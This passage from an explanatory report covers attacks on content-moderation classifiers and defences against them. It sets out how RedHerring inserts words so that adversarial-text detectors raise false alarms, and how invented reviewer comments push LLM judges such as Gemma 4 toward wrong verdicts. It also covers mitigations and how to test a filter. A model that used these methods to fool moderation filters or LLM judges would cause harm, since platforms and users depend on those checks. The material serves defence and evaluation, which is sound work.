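- WDR removes each word in turn and uses a trained model to judge whether the resulting changes in score look like those of an attacked text.
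- UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the text's internal numbers and raises an alarm if the verdict changes, because attacked texts tend to lie close to the boundary between categories.

RedHerring makes the detector raise an alarm while the classifier still gives the right answer. It finds the word that most affects the classifier's output and uses a BERT model to generate candidate words to insert beside it. It keeps an insertion that sets off the detector without changing the classifier's output. If no candidate does this, it inserts the one that brings the detector closest to an alarm and repeats the process with the next word. The attacker needs the scores of both programs but not their parameters.

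Rusert used one dataset of news articles sorted by topic (AG News) and three of film reviews (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2), and tested three of four classifiers (ALBERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and BERT) on each. The table shows the average share of texts that set off each detector before and after the attack.

| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 13% → 39% | 17% → 65% | 13% → 58% |
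| IMDB | 14% → 34% | 11% → 82% | 23% → 44% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 34% → 88% | 16% → 86% | 25% → 74% |
| SST-2 | 37% → 92% | 25% → 85% | 33% → 74% |

The classifiers were 3 to 8 points more accurate on average on the altered texts, because the attack discards any insertion that would cause a misclassification. The attack was most effective on short reviews, where one added word makes more difference. A separate test with the language model T5 as the classifier gave similar results.

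Whether these alarms are errors is debatable, since someone had tampered with the text. Rusert counts them as errors because the tampering didn't mislead the classifier, and a moderator who keeps seeing such alarms may stop trusting the detector. Three people who examined 40 RedHerring texts agreed with the detector 41 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for untouched texts.

The false-positive rates from before the attack are a more basic problem. On a platform with 10 million ordinary posts a day, a detector that flags 11 per cent of unaltered texts would send 1.1 million posts to moderators daily.

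Rusert proposes ignoring an alarm when the classifier is highly confident, because attacks on the classifier usually lower its confidence. With a cut-off of about 0.9, the share of RedHerring texts that FGWS handled correctly on AG News rose from 34.9 to 82.6 per cent, but the share of real attacks it caught fell from 96.8 to 88.9 per cent. An attacker who knew about the rule could try to keep the classifier's confidence just below the cut-off. Adversarial training helped much less, raising WDR's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 3–11 per cent to 12–16 per cent.

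### After a post is flagged

Some safeguards limit the damage from a false positive without changing the classifier. A platform can label a post instead of removing it, as Twitter did with the tweets about oxygen. Anyone can still read the post, and the author and readers can see the mistake. But Facebook found that people usually didn't go on to view posts behind its warnings, so a mistaken label can still do harm. A label is also a poor response to a real threat or a leaked home address.

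Many platforms send uncertain cases to human reviewers, and *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), a study of image moderation, recommends further review for high-risk cases. Reviewing only uncertain cases works poorly against a successful trigger, because it can make a classifier confidently wrong. A platform that also reviews a random sample of confident flags would find some of these errors.

Reviewers can introduce errors too. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a language model reconsiders its verdict after reading a reviewer's comment. The researchers wrote false comments that proposed a different standard and gave an invented reason for the wrong verdict. On a collection focused on implicit hate speech, these comments raised GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 23 to 55 per cent and that of Google's small Gemma 4 model from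 29 to 85 per cent. Most models were easier to push towards "hateful" than "normal", but Llama 3.1 was easier to push towards "normal".

Telling models to judge the post without relying on the reviewer helped some much more than others. On a second collection of posts, it raised the share of harmless posts that Qwen3 judged correctly from 6 to 47 per cent, still below the original 67 per cent. A platform could also have a second reviewer decide without seeing the first reviewer's comment.

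Alerts on sudden rises in flags can reveal an attack or a faulty update. They need to track narrow groups of posts, because a narrow attack barely changes the platform's total. If a phrase appears in 1,000 posts a day and the filter usually flags about 10 of them, a jump to 100 is obvious. The alert can't show whether the new flags are wrong, so someone has to read a sample. If the platform automatically suspends the filter after every alert, attackers could trigger an alert to get violating posts through.

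Appeals can correct errors that every other safeguard missed, but often only after the post has lost most of its audience. They work best when the reviewer has not seen the classifier's decision or the number of reports. If an appeal succeeds, the platform should also correct the post's training label.

### Testing a filter before use

Developers often set aside a random part of their data for testing. This part contains the same shortcuts as the training data, so a classifier that relies on them still scores well. It also contains few examples of the cases that matter most. If 20 of 10,000 test posts are corrections of a false claim and the filter flags all of them, its accuracy drops by only 0.2 points. For the same reason, RoBERTa's loss of about two fifths of the toxic comments barely showed in its Jigsaw results. A random test set also contains no posts written to fool the filter.

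Paired examples can show when a filter relies on shortcuts. HateCheck matches harmless sentences with similar hateful ones, and a developer can pair false claims with corrections in the same way. The filter should get credit only when it judges both texts in a pair correctly. A filter that flags everything would then score zero, whereas it would score 50 per cent if each text were counted separately.

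Developers should also keep whole datasets and types of attack out of the training data. Salman and colleagues' BERT filter caught 910 of 913 scam messages from a separate collection. But the collection had no legitimate messages, so a filter that flagged everything would have caught all 913. A test of false positives needs harmless text that differs from the training data, for example in community, dialect or subject.

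Attacks in the two directions need separate results. For false-positive attacks, the success rate should be

harmless texts passed before the attack and flagged after it / harmless texts passed before the attack,

and people should check that the altered texts are still harmless. One of the defences that Lu and colleagues tried shows how a combined figure can mislead. They placed a comment supporting the correct verdict before the false one, which raised Gemma 4's overall accuracy under attack from 47 to 61 per cent. But the share of harmless posts it judged correctly fell from 30 to 24 per cent.

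A test also needs enough harmless texts. If a filter wrongly flags none of n randomly chosen harmless texts, its true false positive rate is below 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The filter in the earlier example needed a rate of about 0.045 per cent to reach a precision of 91 per cent. To show that it meets this rate, a platform would have to test it on about 6,700 randomly chosen harmless posts without a single false flag. The platform would also need a separate sample for each language or community it wants to check.
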